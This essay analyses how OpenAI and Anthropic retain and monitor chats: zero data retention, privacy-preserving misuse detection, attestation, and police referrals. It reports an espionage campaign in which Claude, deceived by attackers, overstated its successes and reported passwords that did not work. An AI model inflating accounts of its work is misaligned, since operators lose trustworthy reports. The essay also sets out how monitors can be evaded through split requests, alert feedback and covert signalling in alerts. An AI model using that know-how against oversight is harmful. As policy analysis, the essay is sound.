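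The federal law doesn't require providers to search for such material, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI scans for it. Once a scan has found a possible case, someone has to establish whether there is anything to report, because a classifier's score is a poor basis for accusing a customer of a serious crime. As a result, a reviewer may see a doctor's photograph of a child's rash despite the hospital's ZDR agreement.

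This exception is narrow. Anthropic's standing exception to ZDR is much wider, because it covers conversations that its safety systems flag on any subject.

### Anthropic's rule of 9 June 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it stopped routinely offering zero data retention on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires 30-day retention of prompts and replies on every platform that offers a Mythos-class model.

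People with personal accounts noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their chats. The rule affected organisations that had arranged for zero data retention (ZDR). They can turn on retention in one workspace, a separately managed part of their account, and keep ZDR in the others. Requests to Fable 5 from a workspace without retention return an API error. Customers who use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud must also accept retention, but the stored text stays with the cloud company.

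Anthropic justifies the rule by saying that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its examples include the espionage and extortion campaigns mentioned earlier and a burst of hundreds of attempts at one prompt. At launch, Anthropic also said the data would help reduce false alarms and promised not to train new Claude models on it.

These examples don't show that 30 days is the right period. A one-day log would usually be enough to catch a program that sends hundreds of prompts within an hour, but even a 30-day log would hold only part of an espionage campaign that lasts longer than a month. Thirty days looks like a compromise, with the advantage of being familiar because OpenAI uses the same period for its API logs.

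Anthropic has also made an exception for some eligible customers, who can now get ZDR on its Fable models for their own internal applications. The offer lasts until they can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can keep the stored data on cloud servers that the customer controls. Anthropic evidently tolerates the extra risk for a while when the software is for internal use and it knows who the customer is.

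The June rule came with limits on who could read the stored conversations. Anthropic said that its employees could open one only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Only a small set of approved reviewers could do this, using software that stopped them from exporting, copying or downloading the text. A tamper-proof log recorded every time they opened a conversation.

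Anthropic has since changed some of this wording. The approved reviewers and the tamper-proof log remain, but the current version contains no statement about exporting or copying. It also drops the word "serious" from the description of potential harm, and a flag for such harm is now just one example of what can lead to human review. In June, the exception to deletion after 30 days covered conversations in a safety investigation. It now covers any conversation that the automated systems have flagged.

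A customer who accepted retention because of the June wording won't find the same assurances in the current version. This doesn't show that reviewers now face fewer restrictions, and the export block may well still be in place.

### How often staff read chats

Terms like these set out what a provider promises and what it allows itself to do. A customer can cite them in a complaint if the provider breaks them, but they don't show how often staff open conversations or how well staff follow the rules. Google's notice, for instance, says that reviewers read "a subset" of chats, which could mean one in ten or one in a million.

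OpenAI says it logs all access to ChatGPT users' content, and Anthropic logs access to retained conversations from its Mythos-class models. Both companies could presumably count how many conversations their staff have opened. They could publish the totals without revealing anything a user wrote.

An outside audit is better evidence than a company's own promise. OpenAI (2026) reports that it completed a SOC 2 audit, in which independent accountants examine a company's controls against set criteria, and that its controls met industry standards for security and confidentiality. The accountants can test whether a company restricts access to the right staff, but they don't normally count how many conversations those staff read or judge whether they needed to read each one.

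Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feed that shows some business customers each time an employee views their stored prompts or replies. Each entry gives the time, the message's identifier, the employee's department and the reason, which is either a safety review or an incident affecting the customer. It doesn't name the employee, and it can take two business days to appear.

A customer that keeps its own list of message identifiers can work out which request the employee read. If the feed stays empty for a month, nobody at Anthropic has viewed the text it covers, although software may have scanned all of it. The customer still has to trust that Anthropic's tools record every view. A customer that also encrypts its data with its own key gets a partial check, because its cloud provider separately logs when Anthropic uses the key. But Anthropic's systems hold the key for short periods,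 so one log entry may cover several readings.

The feed is available only on request, to API customers that Anthropic considers eligible. It does not cover the Claude app that companies give their employees, or personal accounts.

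## Monitoring without letting the provider's staff read the chats

In June 2026, Anthropic made 30-day data retention a condition of using its most capable models, a rule that was hardest on firms that handle other people's confidential information. Anthropic later acknowledged that such firms have to notify their customers and update contracts when they let another company hold their data. Many of them must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that financial, healthcare and legal businesses had been unable to adopt the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*,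 from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring retention. On 19 August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for misuse across many requests while keeping the text from OpenAI's staff. The post criticised "some recent frontier-model deployments" that required retention, without naming Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

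A day later Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was preparing to soften its rule. On 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), making much the same promises as OpenAI. Anthropic had developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system.

Eligible organisations can now use both systems. OpenAI began rolling out PSP on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. It has also published the technical white paper it promised. Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS in late November, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026). People with personal ChatGPT or Claude accounts keep the ordinary storage terms.

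### How OpenAI's system handles two suspicious questions

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what PSP should catch. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Suppose this person works at a firm that uses OpenAI's API under zero data retention (ZDR).

1. OpenAI's automated checks judge each exchange separately, as they already do for ZDR customers.
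2. If a safety classifier refers an exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it, PSP encrypts the prompt and reply. It writes them to the firm's own storage account at Amazon or Microsoft, where they expire after 30 days. The firm must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of each record's location, but no copy.
3. OpenAI's software reads related records together. If the firm has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt them.
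4. If the software detects a pattern, the firm receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. The firm investigates, using its own records. OpenAI decides from the category and severity whether to act against the account, and the firm can send it some of the text if it wants to appeal.

Convective takes the storage details from OpenAI's developer guide and points out that few compliance teams would expect "zero retention" to leave 30 days of encrypted conversations in their own storage.

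Storing only referred and sampled exchanges protects privacy, but it could also leave gaps. Suppose an attack consists of 20 requests, the classifier refers none of them, and PSP samples 1% of traffic. The software needs at least two of the 20 to notice a connection, and the chance that it gets them is

1 − 0.99^20 − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19,

or about 1.7%. With a 10% sample it would be 61%. OpenAI can avoid most of this problem by having the classifier refer anything mildly suspicious, since a mistaken referral only takes up storage space and doesn't interrupt the user.

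In a second version, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, the encrypted text sits on OpenAI's own servers, and staff may not read it unless the law requires them to. Under its terms, OpenAI can move a ZDR customer to this version for particular models after written notice, even if it doesn't suspect misuse. OpenAI's assurance that ZDR would survive its next models is therefore weaker than it sounded in August. In the preview, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to text on its servers, but its API terms describe the logs only as encrypted.

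### How Anthropic's system handles them

Under EFS, Anthropic's live classifiers also check each request first. The prompts and replies then go to storage that the customer controls, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The customer sets the access rules and can encrypt the data with its own key. The payments company Stripe, for instance, plans to keep its conversation logs in its own Amazon account.

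Automated systems then scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They also look for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. When the systems connect Houze's two questions, they create a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team retrieves the report from storage or through an API and looks up the conversations itself.

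Anthropic runs the monitoring software for customers who buy Claude on its own platform. For Amazon Bedrock and for Claude models that Google manages, the cloud company runs it, and the data never leaves that company's environment.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, although the customer pays its cloud company for storage. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company could choose its own storage and still let Anthropic's reviewers read the chats. Under EFS, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and doesn't run its hosted agents. With Anthropic's most capable models, a customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs, which make the model reply in a fixed format that other software can read.

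| | OpenAI: PSP with ZDR | OpenAI: Private Retention with PSP | Anthropic: EFS with all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | The customer's cloud storage | OpenAI's servers | The customer's cloud storage |
| What is stored | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | Flagged exchanges and a sample | Prompts and replies in a rolling window |
| Who holds the keys | The customer can require its own key | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer |
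| What reads the text | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's software | Software run by Anthropic or the cloud company |
| Where alerts go | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | Safety Case to the customer |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Who can suspend service | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not specified in the announcement |

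OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring systems differ most in who learns of an alert. OpenAI's staff receive a category and a severity, which lets them act on the alert but not verify it. Anthropic sends the flag to the customer for review and has not specified how much of it, if any, its own staff receive.

Anthropic's documents also don't make clear whether it can keep flagged conversations under EFS. Anthropic promises to keep no copy, but it presents EFS as a form of ZDR, and the rule that lets it keep flagged conversations for two years despite ZDR makes no exception for EFS. A bank about to sign up should ask for an answer in its contract.

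### Sealed computers, and what they can prove

In both designs, software has to decrypt the conversations before it can search them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise about what employees can see from a promise about what a company's systems can see. The customer has to trust that the software sends out only the alert and that no engineer can access the text while it is decrypted.

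Customers can check a little of this today. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, a customer can revoke its key at any time. The cloud provider's log can show that something used the key at a particular time, but not whether a misuse detector or an engineer then read the text. In late August neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI's white paper has since added technical detail, but a customer can't tell from a document what is running on a server. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reported that Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, considers the approach entirely feasible and verification the difficult part.

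Confidential computing is the best available way to monitor chats without letting the provider's staff read them. A processor with this feature encrypts a region of memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the server's operating system and administrators see only scrambled data there. Remote attestation lets someone on another computer check which program is running in that region.

1. When the program loads, the processor computes a hash of it, a short string of digits that would change if anyone altered even one character of the code.
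2. The customer's key service sends the server a random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a secret key, which the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. It releases the decryption key only if both are correct.

If an engineer added a line that copied prompts to a staff folder, the program's hash would change and the key service would not release the key. The customer would no longer have to trust the provider about which program reads its data.

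A filter inside such an environment works on the same decrypted text as an ordinary filter, so it can enforce the same rules. It can also keep an encrypted record between sessions. The environment can restrict the filter to sending only specified alerts. This restriction is a safety property in Schneider's sense, because a gate can check each message before it leaves.

Such a limit holds even if the filter is faulty or malicious. With ten categories and four severities, each alert is one of 40 possible messages and carries at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of information. A rigged filter could use the alerts as a code, but a thousand of them would carry only about 665 bytes, roughly a hundred words of English (slightly more if the filter also encoded information in their timing). The provider could therefore publish the small gate for everyone to inspect and keep the classifier secret so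 that attackers couldn't study it for weaknesses.

Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these techniques give stronger and easier-to-audit guarantees than company policy can. He leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, and he lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. Each update changes the hash, so every customer would have to approve the new version first, but a provider wants to correct its filter within hours after somebody publishes a new jailbreak. If customers approve anything the provider signs, they are back to trusting the provider. A public log of every approved version would be a reasonable compromise, since outsiders could at least find out later if a bad one had run.

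Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it works well, so a filter with a high false positive rate can still have a valid hash. The hardware can also be compromised. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems, and whoever runs the data centre has that access.

OpenAI's August preview and Anthropic's September announcement describe who controls the keys but don't mention attestation. Without attestation, users still have to trust the provider's claim that its staff cannot read the chats, though that claim has better technical support than a rule against looking.

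### When the customer is the attacker

A bank has good reason to act on a flag about one of its employees. It can match the account to a name and ask what that person was working on. It also wants to know about any use of its stolen credentials, which Anthropic gives as one of the main things EFS should detect. The customer's security team can probably investigate both kinds of case better than the provider's can.

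The arrangement works badly if the customer is the attacker or a reseller that makes money from an abusive user. The alert then goes to someone who will ignore it and can use it to learn which activity the monitor noticed. An attacker could change tactics and see whether the alerts stop. PSP has the same weakness because OpenAI's customers also receive the full alert, but OpenAI learns the category and severity and can close the account without the customer's help.

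In this situation, the live classifiers still block requests, and Anthropic could use their stored results to close an account that repeatedly triggers them. To act against a patient attacker who sends only harmless-looking pieces, Anthropic would also have to see the Safety Cases, or at least be able to count them.

The customer also controls the records, so the software can't read them if the customer deletes them early or revokes its key. OpenAI should be able to tell from its index that records have disappeared, and a provider can stop serving a customer whose storage doesn't work. A sensible contract would make missing records grounds for suspension.

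Both companies limit the risk by choosing their customers. OpenAI requires prior approval for ZDR, and Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible for EFS. A well-known bank, for example, is unlikely to be a front for hackers. This is a good defence while the programmes are small, but it will weaken if they grow to include thousands of little-known software firms, each with its own users. Anthropic has said it is working on support for third-party products that serve eligible customers.

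### Alerts that the provider cannot check

Suppose OpenAI receives a high-severity hacking alert about a hospital's account. The alert would look the same whether the hospital had hired someone to test its security or an intruder was using its credentials. In the earlier example of a billion requests, only 1 flag in 57 was correct. A monitor that combines several requests should do better, but OpenAI's staff can't open the conversations to find out how much better. If they suspend the account, they may disrupt legitimate work, and if they wait, an attack may continue.

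OpenAI says customers can investigate in their own systems and choose to share relevant information when they appeal. But a company whose service has stopped will feel strong pressure to hand over the text, even though it joined the scheme to avoid doing so. A law firm may not be allowed to hand over privileged material at all, and would then have to appeal without that evidence.

Anthropic puts human reviewers back into the process, but they work for the customer. It accepts that human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, and says that regulated customers wanted to use their own. This suits a large bank, which already employs people with the right clearance. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A company with no security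 team could leave its Safety Cases unread for months. Gogia similarly argues that OpenAI's design moves the burden of investigation to the customer without reducing it.

The provider also loses a way to improve its filters. Under EFS, Anthropic doesn't train its classifiers on customers' conversations, according to Pogorelec. It will learn about a false alarm only if a customer reports it, and customers may close an alert they find silly without reporting it. Missed attacks are even harder to discover, because no one at Anthropic can browse the traffic for kinds of misuse that the software doesn't yet detect.

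### Attacks that span several customers

An attacker with accounts at two companies could ask one of Houze's questions through each. Controlled tests have shown that grouping requests by content can catch attacks spread over many accounts, but the monitor in those tests could compare any conversation with any other. Under PSP and EFS, the text is in separate storage accounts, often under separate keys. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that checks of single exchanges miss, and Anthropic says EFS preserves monitoring "across time and accounts". Neither company says in its announcement whether the software can compare one customer's conversations with another's.

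If it can't, the provider could try to combine the alerts. This would help if ten customers had unusual alerts in the same hour. It would do little for the two questions, since neither would raise an alert alone, and a category and severity can't show that two alerts concern the same target. EFS divides the evidence further, because Amazon and Google run the safeguards for some customers. An attacker who used Claude through two cloud companies might leave half the evidence with each.

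Software could in principle compare customers' records inside a sealed environment and release only the result. But each customer's key service would have to approve a program that also reads other companies' data, and it would be hard to persuade a bank's lawyers to allow that.

Anthropic had already built Clio, a tool for finding patterns across many accounts, at a time when it held all the text itself (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). One language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones. Another model writes a title and description for each group, and Clio discards groups that represent too few users. A final model checks the descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them. An analyst might learn that several thousand people had asked for help with job applications, without reading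 any of their CVs.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also used a language model to rate how much private information remained after each stage, and found almost none in the final descriptions. The accuracy result is convincing for broad topics, but the privacy result depends on a model noticing what could identify someone, and models can miss an unusual combination of details that a neighbour would recognise.

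Clio was useful for enforcement as well as research, though Anthropic did not use its output for automatic enforcement. It found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. A customer reviewing only its own Safety Cases could not have found that network. But Clio needs a log that the provider's software can read in full, and because Clio discards small groups, analysts don't see most lone attackers.

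Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with Claude. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, replaced Clio's series of precautions with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect what the analyst sees. In its simplest form, for any possible report,

P(report with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(report without it),

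where ε is a number that the designer chooses and a smaller ε gives more privacy.

The same limit applies to anyone who uses the report to detect misuse. If ε is 0.1 and an alarm based on the report goes off by mistake 1% of the time, adding one harmful conversation can raise its chance of going off to at most 1.1%. The limit loosens as related conversations accumulate. With 50 of them, the chance can rise by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148, so the limit no longer prevents detection. A provider could therefore use such a tool to find a large spam network, but would need another method to find one person asking one dangerous question.

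## What reviewing logs has led to: bans, exposed campaigns and police reports

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's private monitoring systems, customers do most of the investigating. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, the attackers were the customers, so Anthropic's own staff had to investigate. They needed stored records of the attackers' activity to do it.

### An espionage campaign made of ordinary requests

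In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days, its staff traced the activity to a group that had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

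The attackers had split the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and had told Claude that they worked for a security firm. Glukhov and colleagues described in theory how permitted parts can add up to a forbidden whole. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than people could have worked.

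The stored logs let Anthropic identify more accounts and work out whom to warn. Anthropic also saw that Claude had taken in far more data than it wrote, and interpreted this as a sign that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. A provider that stored only the size and time of each request could have noticed this imbalance, but it couldn't have told a victim what the attackers had taken.

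Claude often overstated its success and sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work, so a count of break-ins taken straight from the logs would have been too high. Because Anthropic names none of the victims, outsiders can't check its count.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company knows how long the attackers worked before it noticed them. By then they had copied private data from some of the targets, and there were signs that they had passed their access to other teams. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, but warning the victims probably did more good for those already breached, because a ban can't close a back door in a victim's network. Anthropic also informed the authorities, improved its classifiers and published its account on 13 November, about two months after the first detection.

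### Social media posts that led to a propaganda website

The requests in an operation that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 would have been even harder for a live filter to flag, because an honest think tank could ask for very similar social media posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, that generated posts promoting the International Burke Institute. The institute called itself an "expert community", claimed an address in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia.

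OpenAI began by looking into AI-generated social media posts. In its logs, it found that the people behind them had written their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for English text, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. One of them also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at readers in countries including Germany, France and the US, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity.

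Much of the other evidence came from the open web. The operators hadn't used OpenAI's models to write the institute's articles, so the company couldn't use its logs to trace where those came from. OpenAI's investigators checked a sample of 36 articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it under the wrong author's name. They couldn't establish how the operators in Russia were connected to a few people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

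OpenAI doesn't say how long the inquiry took, but it describes the website as it stood on 17 July, more than five weeks before publishing its findings. The operators had registered the site in February 2025. The harm seems to have been small, since typical posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI banned the accounts, which made the posts harder to produce but left the website and channels in place.

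Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked it to edit status reports on covert operations against other opponents at home and abroad, and those reports led OpenAI to discover a much larger effort to suppress dissent.

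OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a separate group that revealed itself in a similar way, by having ChatGPT polish its work reports. Publishing such cases helps other defenders, but groups that read them may stop giving chatbots their work documents, leaving the provider with less evidence in future cases.

A provider also has only its own logs. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the groups OpenAI bans increasingly use models from several companies. A group could write its text with one company's model and make its videos with another's, and neither company would have a record of the whole operation.

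### The published counts

OpenAI disrupted more than 40 malicious networks between February 2024 and October 2025, about two a month, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI October 2025 Threat Intelligence Report Disrupts 40+ Malicious AI Networks* (2025). Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, links 37 group numbers to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. These figures count networks or groups, each of which may have used anywhere from a few accounts to thousands.

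OpenAI also counts its reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and its referrals of users to the police or other authorities over possible violence.

| What OpenAI counted | Period | Number | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety reports | January to June 2025 | 75,027 | 415 |
| Child-safety reports | January to June 2026 | 126,597 | 699 |
| Referrals over possible violence | July to September 2026 | More than 200 | About 2 |

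Child-safety reports far outnumber violence referrals, partly because federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI reports every instance, whether a user uploads or requests the material, and immediately bans the accounts. Violence referrals depend on the company's own judgement of what a person may do.

The number of child-safety reports OpenAI sent rose by 69% in a year, but the number of offenders did not necessarily rise at the same rate. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, and it also counts later additions to a report. More users or better detection could also have raised the total.

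OpenAI says it reviews appeals against its enforcement decisions, but its *Trust & transparency* page gives no totals for bans or appeals. The number of successful appeals would be especially useful, because each successful appeal is a mistake the company has admitted. Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 doesn't include referrals the company makes on its own initiative, according to a Tom's Hardware article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

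OpenAI reported more than 200 violence referrals but didn't say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company has promised a fuller report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months, but it hasn't committed to including any of those details.

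OpenAI says that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news stories as support. One is about a Brazilian farmer whose chats over two months allegedly included plans to attack the police and kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

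His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his prompts, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked some of the evidence about what kind of conversation it was, such as whether a violent prompt followed a reply that set up a piece of fiction. The dates suggest that he was arrested in June, so the referral behind OpenAI's example probably isn't one of the 200.

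### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

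O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account. Staff had then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

OpenAI had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, says the conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. O'Leary's letter doesn't quote the conversations, so readers can't judge whether the staff applied the threshold sensibly.

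The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to contact the police, and that OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Edelson, a law firm with an interest in such cases, repeats this report in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* and says that OpenAI has confirmed part of it. OpenAI admits that it flagged, reviewed and banned the account, but the claim of internal disagreement comes from the Journal's reporting.

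The shooting came eight months after the ban. Even if the reviewers had known in June that she would attack someone the following February, the attack would hardly have counted as imminent, so part of the fault may lie in the test they had to apply. A referral would have given the police eight months to look into her, though nobody can know whether they would have found grounds to act.

The ban didn't keep her off the service either. OpenAI discovered a second account only after her name became public, although it already had a system for recognising banned users who return. CIPPIC refers to "various accounts". A ban is also a much weaker measure here than it was against the hackers, who needed Claude to do most of their work, because a person with a gun doesn't need ChatGPT. Closing her account mainly reduced OpenAI's chance of noticing if she became more dangerous.

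O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds its automated systems use. These are OpenAI's own promises, and it is up to the courts to decide whether it also had a legal duty. British Columbia has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company could have prevented the shooting. In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

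### The Florida arrest

Anthropic contacted the authorities about a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, and they acted within days. According to the arrest report, she wrote to Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the statements, a human review team judged them serious enough to report, and deputies detained her at home without incident.

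*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September. News of the arrest spread widely only in October. The charge is making a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Booking records list a $10,000 bond, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November.

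The charge doesn't establish that she meant to attack anyone. The sheriff says she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary". Anthropic had not commented publicly by early October. Someone who writes an angry sentence may never act on it, and many people in Florida can legally buy a gun, but the two messages together would worry most reviewers. A filter that judged each message alone would have missed the connection.

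Her case could also test what counts as a threat. Florida's law applies only if the writer makes the threat in a way that lets another person view it, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). It presumably wouldn't cover a threat written in a paper diary kept in a locked drawer. If a court decided that the law covers a chat because the provider's staff can read it, a company's decision to review chats would help turn private writing into a crime.

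This was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, according to the headline of *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (Downing, 2026).

### How sure a provider should be before it calls the police

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's earlier rule let staff report a user if a human reviewer found an imminent threat to others. When users wrote about hurting themselves, the company had ChatGPT steer them towards help.

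OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles flagged conversations as of April 2026. Trained staff review what the software flags, and a small number of cases get a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others. The user no longer has to mention a target, a method or a time for OpenAI to do so.

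OpenAI still uses the word "imminent", but says it would now refer an account whose owner killed people eight months later, so the word must have a looser meaning than it did in 2025. This gives reviewers more freedom to act on a real warning, but makes it harder for users to predict when the company will report them.

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since September 2026, permits disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The company's report on government requests applies a narrower test to emergency disclosures, which require a danger of death or serious physical injury. A threat to burn down an empty warehouse could meet the privacy policy's test but not the one for emergency disclosures.

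The case for a low threshold is that a missed attack can cost many lives, whereas a mistaken report may cost a frightening visit from the police. Let p be the chance that a flagged user will attack someone. Let B be the average harm that a referral prevents if the user would have attacked, and C the harm that it does to a user who would not have. Referring the user does more good than harm if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

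p > C / (B + C).

If B is 999 times C, a provider should refer anyone with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking. If everyone it referred had exactly that chance, 999 of every 1,000 would be harmless.

B is smaller than it first appears, because the police can't prevent every attack they hear about. C can be larger than the harm of a brief police visit. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody before any verdict, and if he is innocent, as his lawyer says, one false report did him severe harm.

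The formula also leaves out everyone whom the provider never reports. Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because they are afraid to tell anyone else. If they hear about arrests and stop, they lose whatever help the chatbot might have offered, and the provider loses the warning. Suppose each referral does additional harm D of this kind, whether or not it was correct. The condition becomes

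p > (C + D) / (B + C).

If D is ten times C, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. These numbers are invented. D is probably the hardest quantity to estimate, because people who decide not to type something leave no record.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about B and D. Someone who thinks the police can usually intervene well and that few people will be scared into silence should want many more referrals than OpenAI makes, while someone who expects clumsy policing and widespread silence should want fewer. Data on outcomes would help settle the first question, because the number of referrals alone doesn't show how dangerous the referred users were. If the typical user OpenAI referred last summer had a 1 in 10 chance of attacking, its 200 referrals included about 20 future attackers. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, they probably included none.

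Courts could also lead providers to report more users, by holding them liable for attacks they failed to report but not for honest mistakes in reporting. A cautious company would then report almost everyone it had doubts about.

A provider can take milder steps first, so that less depends on this one decision. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes changes that OpenAI announced in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A question from a parent can be less alarming than the same question from a police officer. But an adult living alone has no linked parent, and a person who gets cut off may move to another chatbot.

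### Misuse that never reaches a report

Every case here began when a provider noticed something, so a group that hid its requests well enough, or ran a model on its own computers, would not appear. A drop in the number of exposed campaigns could mean that misuse had fallen or that attackers had become better at hiding it, and the published counts don't show which.

Providers also choose most of what they disclose. A company gains from describing a spy ring it caught, but gains little from describing an investigation that led nowhere or a harmless customer it banned. The public learned of OpenAI's June 2025 decision only after eight people had died. If nobody had been shot, it would probably have stayed private.

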